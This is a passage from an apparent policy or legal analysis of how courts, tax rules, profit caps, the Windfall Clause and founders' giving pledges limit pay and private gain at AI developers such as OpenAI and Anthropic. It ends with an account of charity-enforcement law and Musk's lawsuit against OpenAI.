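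Tesla had met every target by the time the judge, Kathaleen McCormick of Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled in January 2024. She held that Musk controlled Tesla with only about 22% of its shares. According to the Delaware law firm Morris James (2026), she also held that he had not shown the award was entirely fair. She gave the earlier shareholder vote little weight because Tesla had described directors with close ties to Musk as independent. She asked the question behind p, which is whether Tesla needed to pay this much to keep Musk. He had no plans to leave, and each $50 billion rise in Tesla's value already made him more than $10 billion richer through shares he owned. She cancelled the award. Tesla's shareholders approved it again that June, but she refused to let a vote held after the trial reverse her decision.

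The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025, when the options were worth about $139 billion. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) explains that the court chose the narrowest of three routes and ruled only that cancellation was the wrong remedy. The court did not decide that the pay was fair. A court can cancel a deal only if it can put everyone back where they started. According to the law firm Katten, the court reasoned that cancellation would leave Musk unpaid for six years of work he could not take back, and that the shareholders could not return what they had gained from it. Tornetta won $1 in damages, and the court cut his lawyers' fee from $345 million to about $54.5 million.

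Six weeks earlier, Tesla's shareholders had approved a much larger award. Musk could vote his own shares this time because Tesla had moved to Texas. He can earn roughly another 12% of the company, worth close to $1 trillion, if its value reaches $8.5 trillion and it meets targets such as delivering a million robots. KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year* reports that the AFL-CIO, a union federation, values the plan at $158 billion.

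Courts are therefore a slow and uncertain limit on pay. A lawsuit that began three months after the shareholder vote took seven and a half years, and the court declined to cancel the award because the executive had by then done the work. A future plaintiff might succeed by proposing a smaller award instead of full cancellation, since A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package* (2025) notes that the lower court was wrong to expect Musk's side to come up with an alternative. But the plaintiff would first have to show that the executive controlled the company, and Bell, Kristy and Grasso, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*, find that the judgment leaves many questions about control open. SB 21, passed nine months before the judgment, had already made control harder to prove in newer lawsuits, because a shareholder with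 22% of the votes generally no longer counts as a controller. The smaller fee also gives lawyers less reason to take on such cases. Sherman and Neely (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk’s 2018 Equity Award*, connect McCormick's ruling with the movement of companies out of Delaware, which is another way for a board to escape a strict court.

### Pay limits at charities

US tax law limits pay at charities more directly. Section 4958 of the tax code, known as the excess-benefit rules, applies when a charity gives someone with substantial influence over it more than it receives in return. The section covers anyone who had such influence in the previous five years, along with their close relatives. Private foundations face separate, stricter rules.

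If a charity pays its director $1.5 million for work worth $1 million, the director owes the tax authority 25% of the excess, or $125,000, and must return the $500,000 with interest. A director who doesn't return it in time owes a further tax of 200%, or $1 million. Board members who knowingly approved the payment together owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000. A board can protect itself if members without a conflict of interest approve the pay, compare it with pay elsewhere and write down their reasons. The tax authority must then prove that the amount was unreasonable.

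The rules define reasonable pay as what similar organizations would pay for similar work, and they allow comparison with for-profit companies. So a charity that competes with Google for researchers may pay something like Google's rates. OpenAI did so in 2016, when it was only a nonprofit, paying its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million. It could not offer shares, because a charity has none.

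*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, recounts that OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and that its employees moved there and received shares. The excess-benefit rules can cover payments by a company that a charity controls, but the regulations define control as owning more than half of the shares, by votes or by value. The OpenAI Foundation now owns about a quarter by value, though it also appoints the company's directors, so a tax lawyer might argue that it still controls the votes. Even then, the rules would cover only people with influence over the Foundation, such as Altman, who sits on its board. A researcher at the company with $50 million in shares and no say in the Foundation would not be covered.

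### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay

*AI Investors’ Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire* (Muppidi and Mascarenhas) puts OpenAI's share-based pay at $4.4 billion in one year, apparently 2024, or 119% of its revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that share-based pay had reached an average of about $1.5 million per employee and a total of about 46% of that year's revenue. Competition explains at least some of the high pay. OpenAI signalled that it would raise pay for some employees after Meta recruited several of its researchers, according to *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* (Muppidi).

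Even when these awards are fair, they reduce the Foundation's share of the company, which is s in the formula. If a company issues new shares to its staff equal to 3% of its existing shares every year, a foundation that starts with 25% has about 21.6% after five years. The Foundation is better off only if the staff add enough to the company's value to make up for this smaller share.

Anthropic's figures are larger because its share price has risen so much. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that at the public offering, employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offering price of $83, these were worth close to $250 billion, or roughly $45 million for each of about 5,300 employees. Holdings varied widely, and Cameron cites an outside estimate that about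 600 early employees have more than $100 million each.

Most of that $250 billion does not belong in p. Someone who accepted options at $2.91 took a risk, and the board did not decide that the price would reach $83. Measuring p requires comparing the value of each award on the day Anthropic granted it with the person's next best offer, and nobody outside the company has those figures. The sum resembles pay for luck, since the whole industry has boomed and employees at an ordinary AI company with the same options would also have gained.

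Staff can already sell some of these shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic (2026) stated that existing holders, whom it did not identify, were selling 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in its offering. Their shares made up 2.4% of the offering and were worth just under $2 billion.

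Executives' annual pay at Anthropic looks modest beside this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $18 million in 2025, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, received $16.4 million, KSL reports. The average for chief executives of S&P 500 companies was $22.8 million. In July 2026 Anthropic doubled both siblings' salaries to $1.4 million, and its board has promised them more shares, some conditional on staying and some on the public offering. But each of the seven co-founders also holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), worth about $20 billion at $83 a share. A 1% rise in the share price is therefore worth as much to Dario Amodei as eleven years of his 2025 pay, so new share awards matter more than salaries in judging whether the founders take too much. Bebchuk and Fried's worry applies less here than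 at most companies, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the Amodeis, chooses most of the directors who approve those awards.

Altman's pay is unusual. OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 shows that it paid him $76,001. In October 2026 he again confirmed that he owns no OpenAI shares directly and has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator, the startup fund he used to run. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he now considers this arrangement a mistake, because people distrust a motive they can't see. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true" and that he wanted interesting, important work.

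Because Altman owns no shares, his pay takes almost nothing from the Foundation and he has little to gain personally from a higher share price. He can still gain from OpenAI's decisions, since he has invested in companies that deal with it. He could also receive shares later. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI's board was discussing a 7% stake for him, though he and the board's chair said there was no such plan. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* reports that in May 2025 he wrote to employees that OpenAI was moving to a structure "where everyone has stock". A 1% stake would be worth $5 billion at the price of the 2025 share sale. Thousands of his colleagues already own shares and so stand to gain from a higher price.

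### Whether shares turn staff against the mission

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that key employees are a greater danger to an AI company's mission than its investors. The note starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They argue that public companies tend to lose their social commitments because a small shareholder who sells to a ruthless bidder doesn't feel responsible for the outcome, and boards become ruthless themselves to keep such bidders away. The usual remedy is to take power from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. But both companies also gave large numbers of shares to employees and suppliers they cannot do without, whom the note calls "superstakeholders". Superstakeholders want profit, as investors do, and can also cripple the company by leaving.

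Employees who live on a salary have reason to dislike risky strategies, because they could lose their jobs if one fails. Shares offset that fear with the chance of a fortune, and skilled AI researchers can find another job quickly anyway. The note's main evidence is the staff revolt that brought Altman back in November 2023. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. The sale went ahead three months later and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

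The timing fits the theory, but the note acknowledges that its account of motives is speculative. Employees may have trusted Altman, resented a board that barely explained itself, or thought that the mission needed a working company. Others have acted against their financial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety, refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The Flaw describes a group of former employees who filed a court brief questioning the company's restructuring. But these people had already left, and Kokotajlo's case shows more clearly that shares can give a company power over its staff, as well as giving staff power over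 the company.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, cite the note as part of the "standard critique" that people appointed to protect a mission will do too little to resist commercial pressure. Fried, who helped develop the theory of weak boards, worries here about boards that are too strong. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the company and damaged their own cause. If so, the staff's resistance looks more like a useful check. Anthropic has since given employees a formal voice through a class of shares with limited votes and no claim on profits.

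The strongest reply to the note is that startups may have to offer staff the chance of very high profits. Weiss reports the common view that they cannot otherwise compete with large technology firms for staff. The note largely agrees, saying that OpenAI paid in shares "out of necessity" because startups have little cash. If an AI company with a public mission can hire good researchers only on these terms, refusing to offer them would protect its mission but leave the work to companies without one.

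Anthropic is no longer short of cash, so it could pay new staff more in cash and less in shares. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it had $131 billion on hand even before its public offering. It already offers senior software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 (Fortune, 2026).

The note proposes keeping share-based pay but making the number of shares depend on safety. An employee would receive more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals, and fewer if it had accidents. But a board that has drifted from the mission may be lenient when it judges whether the company met those goals. Research cited in the note found that executives almost always reach the environmental and social targets in their pay plans. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust could judge instead. A harder problem is that some dangers may take decades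 to appear, and few people would accept a job whose pay arrives that late. Cash avoids both problems, but the company would still have to match offers from Meta and Google, and each extra dollar would come out of V.

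## Profit caps, windfall pledges and founders' promises to give

High pay and valuable shares would matter less if a company had agreed in advance to limit what anyone could earn from it, or to give away any earnings above a certain level. Some AI developers and their founders have made such promises, a few in contracts and others only in public statements.

### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, it capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of what they put in, and it also capped what employees' shares could earn. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The multiple for the first investors was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Because the cap applied to total returns rather than annual profit, the nonprofit might have waited decades for its first dollar from this source.

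OpenAI never published the cap multiples for later investors. Weiss cites a rumor that Microsoft's first $1 billion was capped at 20 times, or $20 billion. The press reported in 2023 that OpenAI would raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times becomes about 620 times after ten years, and an investor whose stake grows more slowly than the cap gets further from it every year.

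According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the company, the nonprofit held about 2% of the ordinary equity in 2023, along with the right to all profits above the caps. Most of what it might one day receive therefore depended on the size of the caps, which the public didn't know. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit a larger stake. Without knowing the old caps, outsiders can't work out whether the exchange was fair.

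Even a published cap would not count what a shareholder earns as a supplier, which is Weiss's first reason for doubting that caps restrain owners. A cap may also strengthen the incentive to tunnel. In the earlier model with k at 10, a controller with half the cash-flow rights diverts 5% of profits. Once that controller reaches the cap, it receives no further dividends, so its best choice is to divert 10%.

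Weiss also argues that capped owners become too cautious with money. In Weiss's example, a startup worth $100 million has two equal owners, each with a veto over safety decisions. One has a cap of $50 million and the other has none. The managers want to add a safety feature. It is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90 million, because it costs more than it saves. The uncapped owner gains $2.5 million on average. The capped owner receives $50 million if the feature pays off and $45 million if it doesn't, an average loss of $2.5 million, and so may veto it. If the cap were $500 million, both owners would want the feature.

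This is a fair objection to caps set close to a stake's present value, but the same caution can also prevent harm. Suppose the managers instead want to rush out a product that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $150 million or cut it to $60 million. The uncapped owner again gains $2.5 million on average, while the capped owner loses $10 million and would veto the launch. When companies are racing to release models, rushed launches may be more common than safety features with uncertain payoffs, though nobody has measured this.

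A more basic weakness of OpenAI's cap was that the company and its investors could renegotiate it. Weiss cites a Reuters report that investors in the $6.6 billion funding round of 2024 made their money conditional on OpenAI removing the cap within two years. The public was not a party to that contract, and only the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object on its behalf.

### The Windfall Clause

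O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a contract that applies to a company's profits as a whole. An AI developer would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, and would sign while such profits were still unlikely, when the promise cost little. The payment depends on the company's yearly profit before income tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. World output is now somewhere near $120 trillion, which gives these thresholds:

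| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Rate on the profit in this band | Band in dollars today |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, as with income tax, so a company always keeps more by earning more. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it pays $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

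They found no company in history that would have reached the 20% band. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that had been profit, Anthropic would be far below the first threshold. The clause is a kind of insurance against one company earning a large part of the world's income, and would do little about ordinary wealth.

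### The case that it would bind

A company's directors need a good reason to give away shareholders' money. Delaware's courts generally defer to directors about donations but expect a gift to be reasonable, and they use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a rough guide. In one case the court allowed a gift to a museum that the two sides valued at between 7% and 17% of the company's net income.

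O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching the profits in their example and would then owe $488 billion every year forever. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they calculate a cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their formula takes off 10% for each year of delay. The usual formula divides by 1.1 instead and gives nearly $1.1 billion, which doesn't change the argument much.

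The cost at signing depends heavily on how likely the profits are. If a company had a 20% chance of those profits and expected them in ten years, the same payments would cost about $414 billion at signing, and a court would find it much harder to call that reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as the profits came closer. But OpenAI's business and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, so their directors can defend a large gift more easily than directors of an ordinary company can.

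Once signed, the clause would be a contract with a distributor, the body that receives and spends the money. US courts often enforce promises to charities even when the charity has given nothing in return. A shareholder who wanted to stop the payments would usually have to sue within about three years of the signing, because later payments don't extend the deadline. A court would also hesitate to cancel the rights of a distributor that had done nothing wrong. These are good defenses against a shareholder's lawsuit, but a company that wanted to escape the clause would have other options.

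### Ways out of the clause

The company couldn't cancel a contract on its own, but it could ask the distributor to accept a change. The distributor might agree to a lower rate if its trustees owed their seats to the company or if it hoped for other gifts from the company. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund couldn't act as an independent distributor in its present form, because Anthropic wholly owns it and would be making a contract with itself.

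Owners could also try to avoid the pledge by moving the profit to another company. A well-drafted clause would count the profits of parents and subsidiaries, and Delaware law wouldn't let a company pay out as dividends money it already owed under the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed would be pointless, since the sale price counts as profit, but this assumes that the buyer and seller have different owners. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes half of every extra dollar of profit. Owners who keep the AI end up with $1.5 trillion. If they sell it for $1 trillion to another firm they own, they keep $500 billion of the price and gain $2 trillion through the other firm, a total of $2.5 trillion. The distributor could sue over this asset tunneling, but would have to prove that the price was too low.

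A company can also reduce its profit legitimately, through generous pay or spending on more computing power, so a fast-growing developer might owe nothing for years. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the payment on the company's market value, which managers can't push down without upsetting shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

Insolvency is a danger mainly before the big profits arrive, since a company that owed large sums under the clause would be among the richest in the world. If a developer failed early, a US bankruptcy court could let a buyer take its models free of most of the developer's obligations. The buyer might then earn the windfall without having promised to share it. The distributor would still have a claim against the failed company, but a share of profits the company had never made would be hard to value.

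The same difficulty arises if a healthy company announces years in advance that it won't pay. The distributor is the natural party to bring a lawsuit, but it would need money and determination to take on what might be the world's most powerful company. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company should pay for the distributor's lawyers, and that the distributor should have access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. They also raise the possibility of letting ordinary people sue over how the distributor manages the money. But people probably could not force the company to pay unless the contract gave the public its own rights.

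### Who has signed, and what has come since

No leading AI developer has announced that it has signed a Windfall Clause, although there are theoretical reasons to expect companies to sign. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modeled companies racing to build very powerful AI. The companies gained from joining in a wide range of situations, more often when the race was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals were. But companies must believe that the others will pay, and the ways out described above give them reasons to doubt it.

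O'Keefe and colleagues also suggested a share-based version, in which a company would issue new shares to a nonprofit if the company's profits or market value passed a certain level. Two developers now have something similar. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant takes effect if the share price rises at least tenfold. Anthropic's optional 2% additions to its Public Benefit Fund also depend on the company's value, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a report that puts the next step near $124.50 a share. Neither arrangement requires anyone to pay out money by a certain date.

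Research on sharing the benefits of AI has meanwhile broadened. In 2025 Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compared three things that rich countries or companies could share with the rest of the world: resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and money. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit with the same name as one of the distribution systems in the 2020 proposal, works on policies for spreading the gains from AI. Such groups can design a fund, but they have no claim on any developer's profits.

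### The founders' pledge at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83.

The pledge isn't legally binding. In the filing for its public offering, Anthropic called the founders' promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and Canelakes reports that the founders haven't decided when to give, how much at a time or to whom. Companies have good reason to be cautious in such filings, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Even so, no charity could sue a founder who backed out, and a founder's heirs would have no duty to keep the promise.

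Founders can make binding promises. O'Keefe and colleagues point to the Founders Pledge, under which technology entrepreneurs commit to giving a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. The Anthropic founders may reasonably want time to choose recipients, and most of their shares are locked up for up to a year after the offering. But a founder who needed time could put the shares in an irrevocable charitable trust now and choose the recipients later.

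The founders won't lose control of the company by giving. Sataua explains that each of them keeps a say over the share with 50.1% of the general vote as long as he or she retains 2% of the ordinary shares held at the offering. The gifts would therefore widen the gap between control rights and cash-flow rights, which usually makes tunneling more tempting, but the effect here is small. The founders together own about 10% of Anthropic and would own about 2% after giving. In the model with k at 10, this raises the share of profit that a controller would divert only from 9% to 9.8%. Anthropic's trust also elects most of the board.

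Employees' promises are further along. About half of the staff take part in a donation program in which Anthropic matches their pledged shares, three for one for earlier hires and one for one for newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. Much of this will go through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity whose donors recommend where the money goes. Donors can't take the money back, but US law sets no date by which the fund must pass it on.

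The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion in late November 2026. Anthropic chose not to make it a charity so that it could give in different ways, including direct payments to groups of people. The drawback is that the shares still belong to a company that Anthropic owns. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors could probably claim them, which they couldn't easily do if a separate charity held them.

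### A stake for the government

In 2026 Altman proposed a 5% stake for a US sovereign wealth fund, which a government invests on its citizens' behalf, as Norway does with its oil revenue. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, a 5% stake in the company would be worth $25 billion, or about $73 for each person in the United States.

A government stake has an advantage over a founder's pledge because the government could vote, collect dividends and sue like any other shareholder. The federal government did something similar in 2025, when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. But it already taxes corporate profits at 21%, and a 5% stake would add a claim on only about 4% of pre-tax profit. If the company issued new shares, a foundation that owned 25% would drop to 23.75%, so part of the government's stake would come from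 wealth already meant for the public. The government would also profit from companies it is supposed to regulate.

A US fund would presumably spend the money on Americans, while OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter first version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) accept that taxing windfall profits might be better overall. But they say a major advantage of a private contract is that it can send money abroad, and they add that persuading a few companies is easier than winning a political majority for tax reform. The second advantage looks weaker now that six years have passed and no leading developer has signed such a contract.

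### How earlier voluntary promises turned out

Some companies have kept voluntary promises. When Google went public in 2004, it said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to a foundation, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that it followed through the next year. The promise was small and came due quickly, so the founders had little time to reconsider.

The Giving Pledge is closer to what Anthropic's founders have promised. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010, and its signers, most of them billionaires, say they will give away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, reviewed the American signers. Of the 57 who joined in the first year, 32 were still billionaires, and the combined wealth of those 32 had nearly quadrupled. Only one living couple among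 the 57, Laura and John Arnold, had given away enough to fulfill the pledge.

Those numbers are less damning than they look, because living signers have until death to give. Signers who have died are a better test, and the institute found that eight of the 22 had met the pledge. The sample is small, and outsiders can't always see what an estate gives, but that is still a poor result for people who chose to promise publicly. The institute also found that about 80% of what the original signers had given went to private foundations, which can take many years to spend it.

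Companies did worse with the Cali Fund, which the countries in the UN's biodiversity treaty launched in February 2025. It asks drug makers, cosmetics makers and other companies that profit from genetic data about plants, animals and microbes to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. Supporters had hoped for as much as $1 billion a year. The first payment, $1,000 from a startup called TierraViva AI, arrived in November 2025.

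The Cali Fund had a clear formula and a recipient ready to take the money, both of which a Windfall Clause would also need. But no company had a duty to pay, and each could see that its competitors weren't paying. A signed Windfall Clause would create that duty, so the fund's record is more relevant to Anthropic's optional 2% additions and the founders' pledge. Unlike the drug companies, the founders wouldn't give anyone a commercial advantage over them by donating their own shares, which may help them keep their pledge.

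## Who can go to court when a charity's assets are misused

Nobody can sue a founder who abandons a voluntary pledge. Property that a charity already owns has stronger protection, because the law forbids anyone to use charitable assets, such as the OpenAI Foundation's shares in OpenAI, for private gain. But someone has to enforce that rule, and the Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity. If insiders took $1 billion of its money, the loss would be about 12 cents a person, and no court could work out who would have received the missing grants.

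Standing is the right to bring a particular case. The beneficiaries of a private trust, such as one that parents set up for their children, are specific people who can sue a dishonest trustee. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, the California judge Traynor (1964) explained that a charity's beneficiaries are usually too indefinite a group to sue, and that usually nobody else is willing to. The law therefore gives the job to the attorney general. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, trace the practice to fifteenth-century England, where the attorney general went to court for the Crown to enforce gifts that benefited the community.

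### What an attorney general can obtain

An attorney general can investigate a charity, sue its directors and ask a court to make them repay money. The court can also replace the board, ban people from running charities or close the charity. Under a doctrine called cy pres, a court normally sends recovered money to another charity with a similar purpose instead of returning it to donors.

NASCO's *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation* (2024), published by the association of state charity officials, gives some examples. A California charity sold its main asset, a building, and paid two people $2.4 million for 25 years of past service. The attorney general alleged that the board had no documents showing the sum was reasonable, and the two returned $1.7 million. In Washington, D.C., the attorney general challenged loans, grants and inflated management fees that went from the NRA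 Foundation, a charity, to the National Rifle Association (NRA). This resembles tunneling, with a charity in place of the company. The 2024 settlement requires the foundation to have its own audit committee and conflict-of-interest policy, and to make the NRA apply for grants in writing.

Sometimes an attorney general can protect assets without suing. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013 with about $18 billion of debt, its creditors wanted the city's art collection, worth about $4.6 billion. Michigan's attorney general issued an opinion that the city held the art in a charitable trust, and the bankruptcy judge concluded that this view would almost certainly win in court. *Charitable Oversight* (2025), by state officials Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, credits the opinion with saving the collection. The opinion surely helped, but foundations, the state and the museum also offered more than $800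 million towards the city's pensions as part of the settlement.

An attorney general can act to protect a charity's property, for example if the OpenAI Foundation's directors sell its shares in OpenAI's business too cheaply. If the business overpays a supplier, though, the loss is mainly a matter for company law, and the Foundation would have to object as a shareholder. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund isn't a charity, so an attorney general probably has no charitable assets there to protect.

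### Directors, donors and beneficiaries

The *Holt* case began with a college that trained osteopaths, physicians who put special emphasis on the muscles and skeleton. In 1961 most of its trustees decided to turn it into an ordinary medical school and drop "osteopathic" from its name. Three of the 26 trustees sued the other 23. California's attorney general, who had concluded that the plan would not harm the public interest, argued that nobody else could sue.

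California's Supreme Court disagreed. Traynor wrote that the attorney general had applied the wrong test, because a charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, even if a new use would also benefit the public. He added that trustees are better placed than any official to notice wrongdoing. The court let the three trustees seek an order stopping the change and a declaration of the college's purpose. It did not decide whether the change broke the trust, because there had been no trial.

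A board majority can often vote a critic out. In 2023 the same court held in *Turner v. Victoria* that a director who had already sued could continue the case after losing the seat. A director who leaves before suing generally can't start one, so a critic may have little time to act. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were OpenAI directors when its board dismissed Altman in 2023, and they lost their seats when he returned a few days later, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

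Donors traditionally can't enforce the terms of a gift unless they reserved the right to do so when they made it. New York departed from this rule in a case about a gift from R. Brinkley Smithers, who in 1971 promised a hospital $10 million for an alcoholism treatment center. The hospital bought a building for the center in Manhattan. In 1995, a year after Smithers died, the hospital announced that it would sell the building and move the center into a hospital ward. His widow, Adele Smithers, demanded to see the accounts, and the hospital admitted that it had been moving money from the center's endowment into its own general fund.

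The attorney general made the hospital return nearly $5 million, but then agreed in 1998 that it could sell the building and give the center only $1 million of the proceeds. Adele Smithers sued on behalf of her husband's estate. While her appeal was pending, a newly elected attorney general got the hospital to give the center all the net proceeds and its lost investment income, but still argued that she had no right to sue. In 2001 the appeals court ruled in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* that she could sue. Justice Ellerin wrote that without Smithers's vigilance, the attorney general would have let the smaller settlement stand.

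A foundation paid for scholarships at the University of Bridgeport, which later closed its nursing school. In 1997, Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the foundation couldn't sue because it had not reserved the right to do so. Many states let the creator of a charitable trust enforce it, but an ordinary gift to a charity may not create a trust. Donors can avoid this uncertainty by writing a right to sue into the terms of the gift. Anthropic's founders could do this when they give away their shares.

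A donor who wins gets no money personally. Adele Smithers asked the court to make the hospital keep its agreement, account for the funds and pay back what it had taken from the center.

Beneficiaries can sue only in unusual cases. New York's highest court allowed it in *Alco Gravure v. Knapp Foundation* because the foundation had to give preference to a small, clearly defined group, which would have lost its claim if the foundation had dissolved. A person who might one day benefit from a charity can't sue, and nearly everyone the OpenAI Foundation is meant to help is in that position.

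The federal Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces the excess-benefit rules on charities' pay and can revoke a charity's tax exemption. But revoking the exemption punishes the organization whose money is missing and does not by itself recover the money. Atkins and colleagues cite a finding that the IRS examines fewer than 1% of tax-exempt organizations each year.

### How much enforcement there is

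Lott and colleagues carried out the first systematic survey of the state offices that oversee charities, using data from 2013 and 2014. They counted about 355 lawyers and other staff in 48 states and territories. Fifteen of these jurisdictions had less than one full-time post for charities, and only nine had ten or more.

Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023. If the number of regulatory staff has not changed since the survey, that is about $1.6 billion a year in new donations for each staff member, not counting what charities already own. Atkins and colleagues say that state resources have stayed largely static, while more than 300,000 new charities gained tax-exempt status from 2020 through 2023. A later Urban Institute analysis of the survey found that the number of staff in an office was related to the range of enforcement it carried out.

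Most offices also learn little about changes in a charity's purpose. Of 44 attorney general offices, 43% required notice of a merger, but only 14% required it when a charity amended its founding document, the kind of change Holt's trustees objected to. When Lott and colleagues interviewed officials, 62% named dishonest fundraising as one of their most common areas of enforcement, while 36% named the way boards run charities.

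Neither the survey nor NASCO's reports give the number of cases the states bring. Many cases end quietly because officials worry that publicity will drive away a charity's donors, so the absence of a lawsuit is poor evidence that a charity has done nothing wrong. NASCO's *Latest News* recently included a two-year prison sentence for the treasurer of an Ohio school booster club who stole more than $40,000. Such work is worthwhile, but it is poor preparation for overseeing a foundation as rich as OpenAI's. The largest offices are much better equipped, but the survey's answers are anonymous, so it does not show how many people work on charities in California or Delaware, the two states most concerned with OpenAI.

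### Musk v. OpenAI

The best-known recent attempt by a donor to enforce a charity's purpose is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk helped found the nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He stopped donating directly in 2017 and left its board in 2018. In August 2024, after founding xAI, a competitor, he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in federal court in California.

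Musk's two main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. To prove the first, he had to show that his dealings with the founders had created a legal trust, and that they had broken it by using his gifts to a charity as the basis of a commercial company. On the second, he argued that Altman and Brockman had profited at the charity's expense. Brockman disclosed during the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach through its investment.

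Like Adele Smithers, Musk wanted the money to go to the charity. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that he also asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and wanted Altman off the board. His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he gave.

During the three-week trial in Oakland, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo questioned Brockman about an early journal entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. OpenAI's side replied that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever and that Musk's donations came with no conditions.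 Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped giving money when they refused, and tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI's lawyers said the suit was an attempt to damage a competitor.

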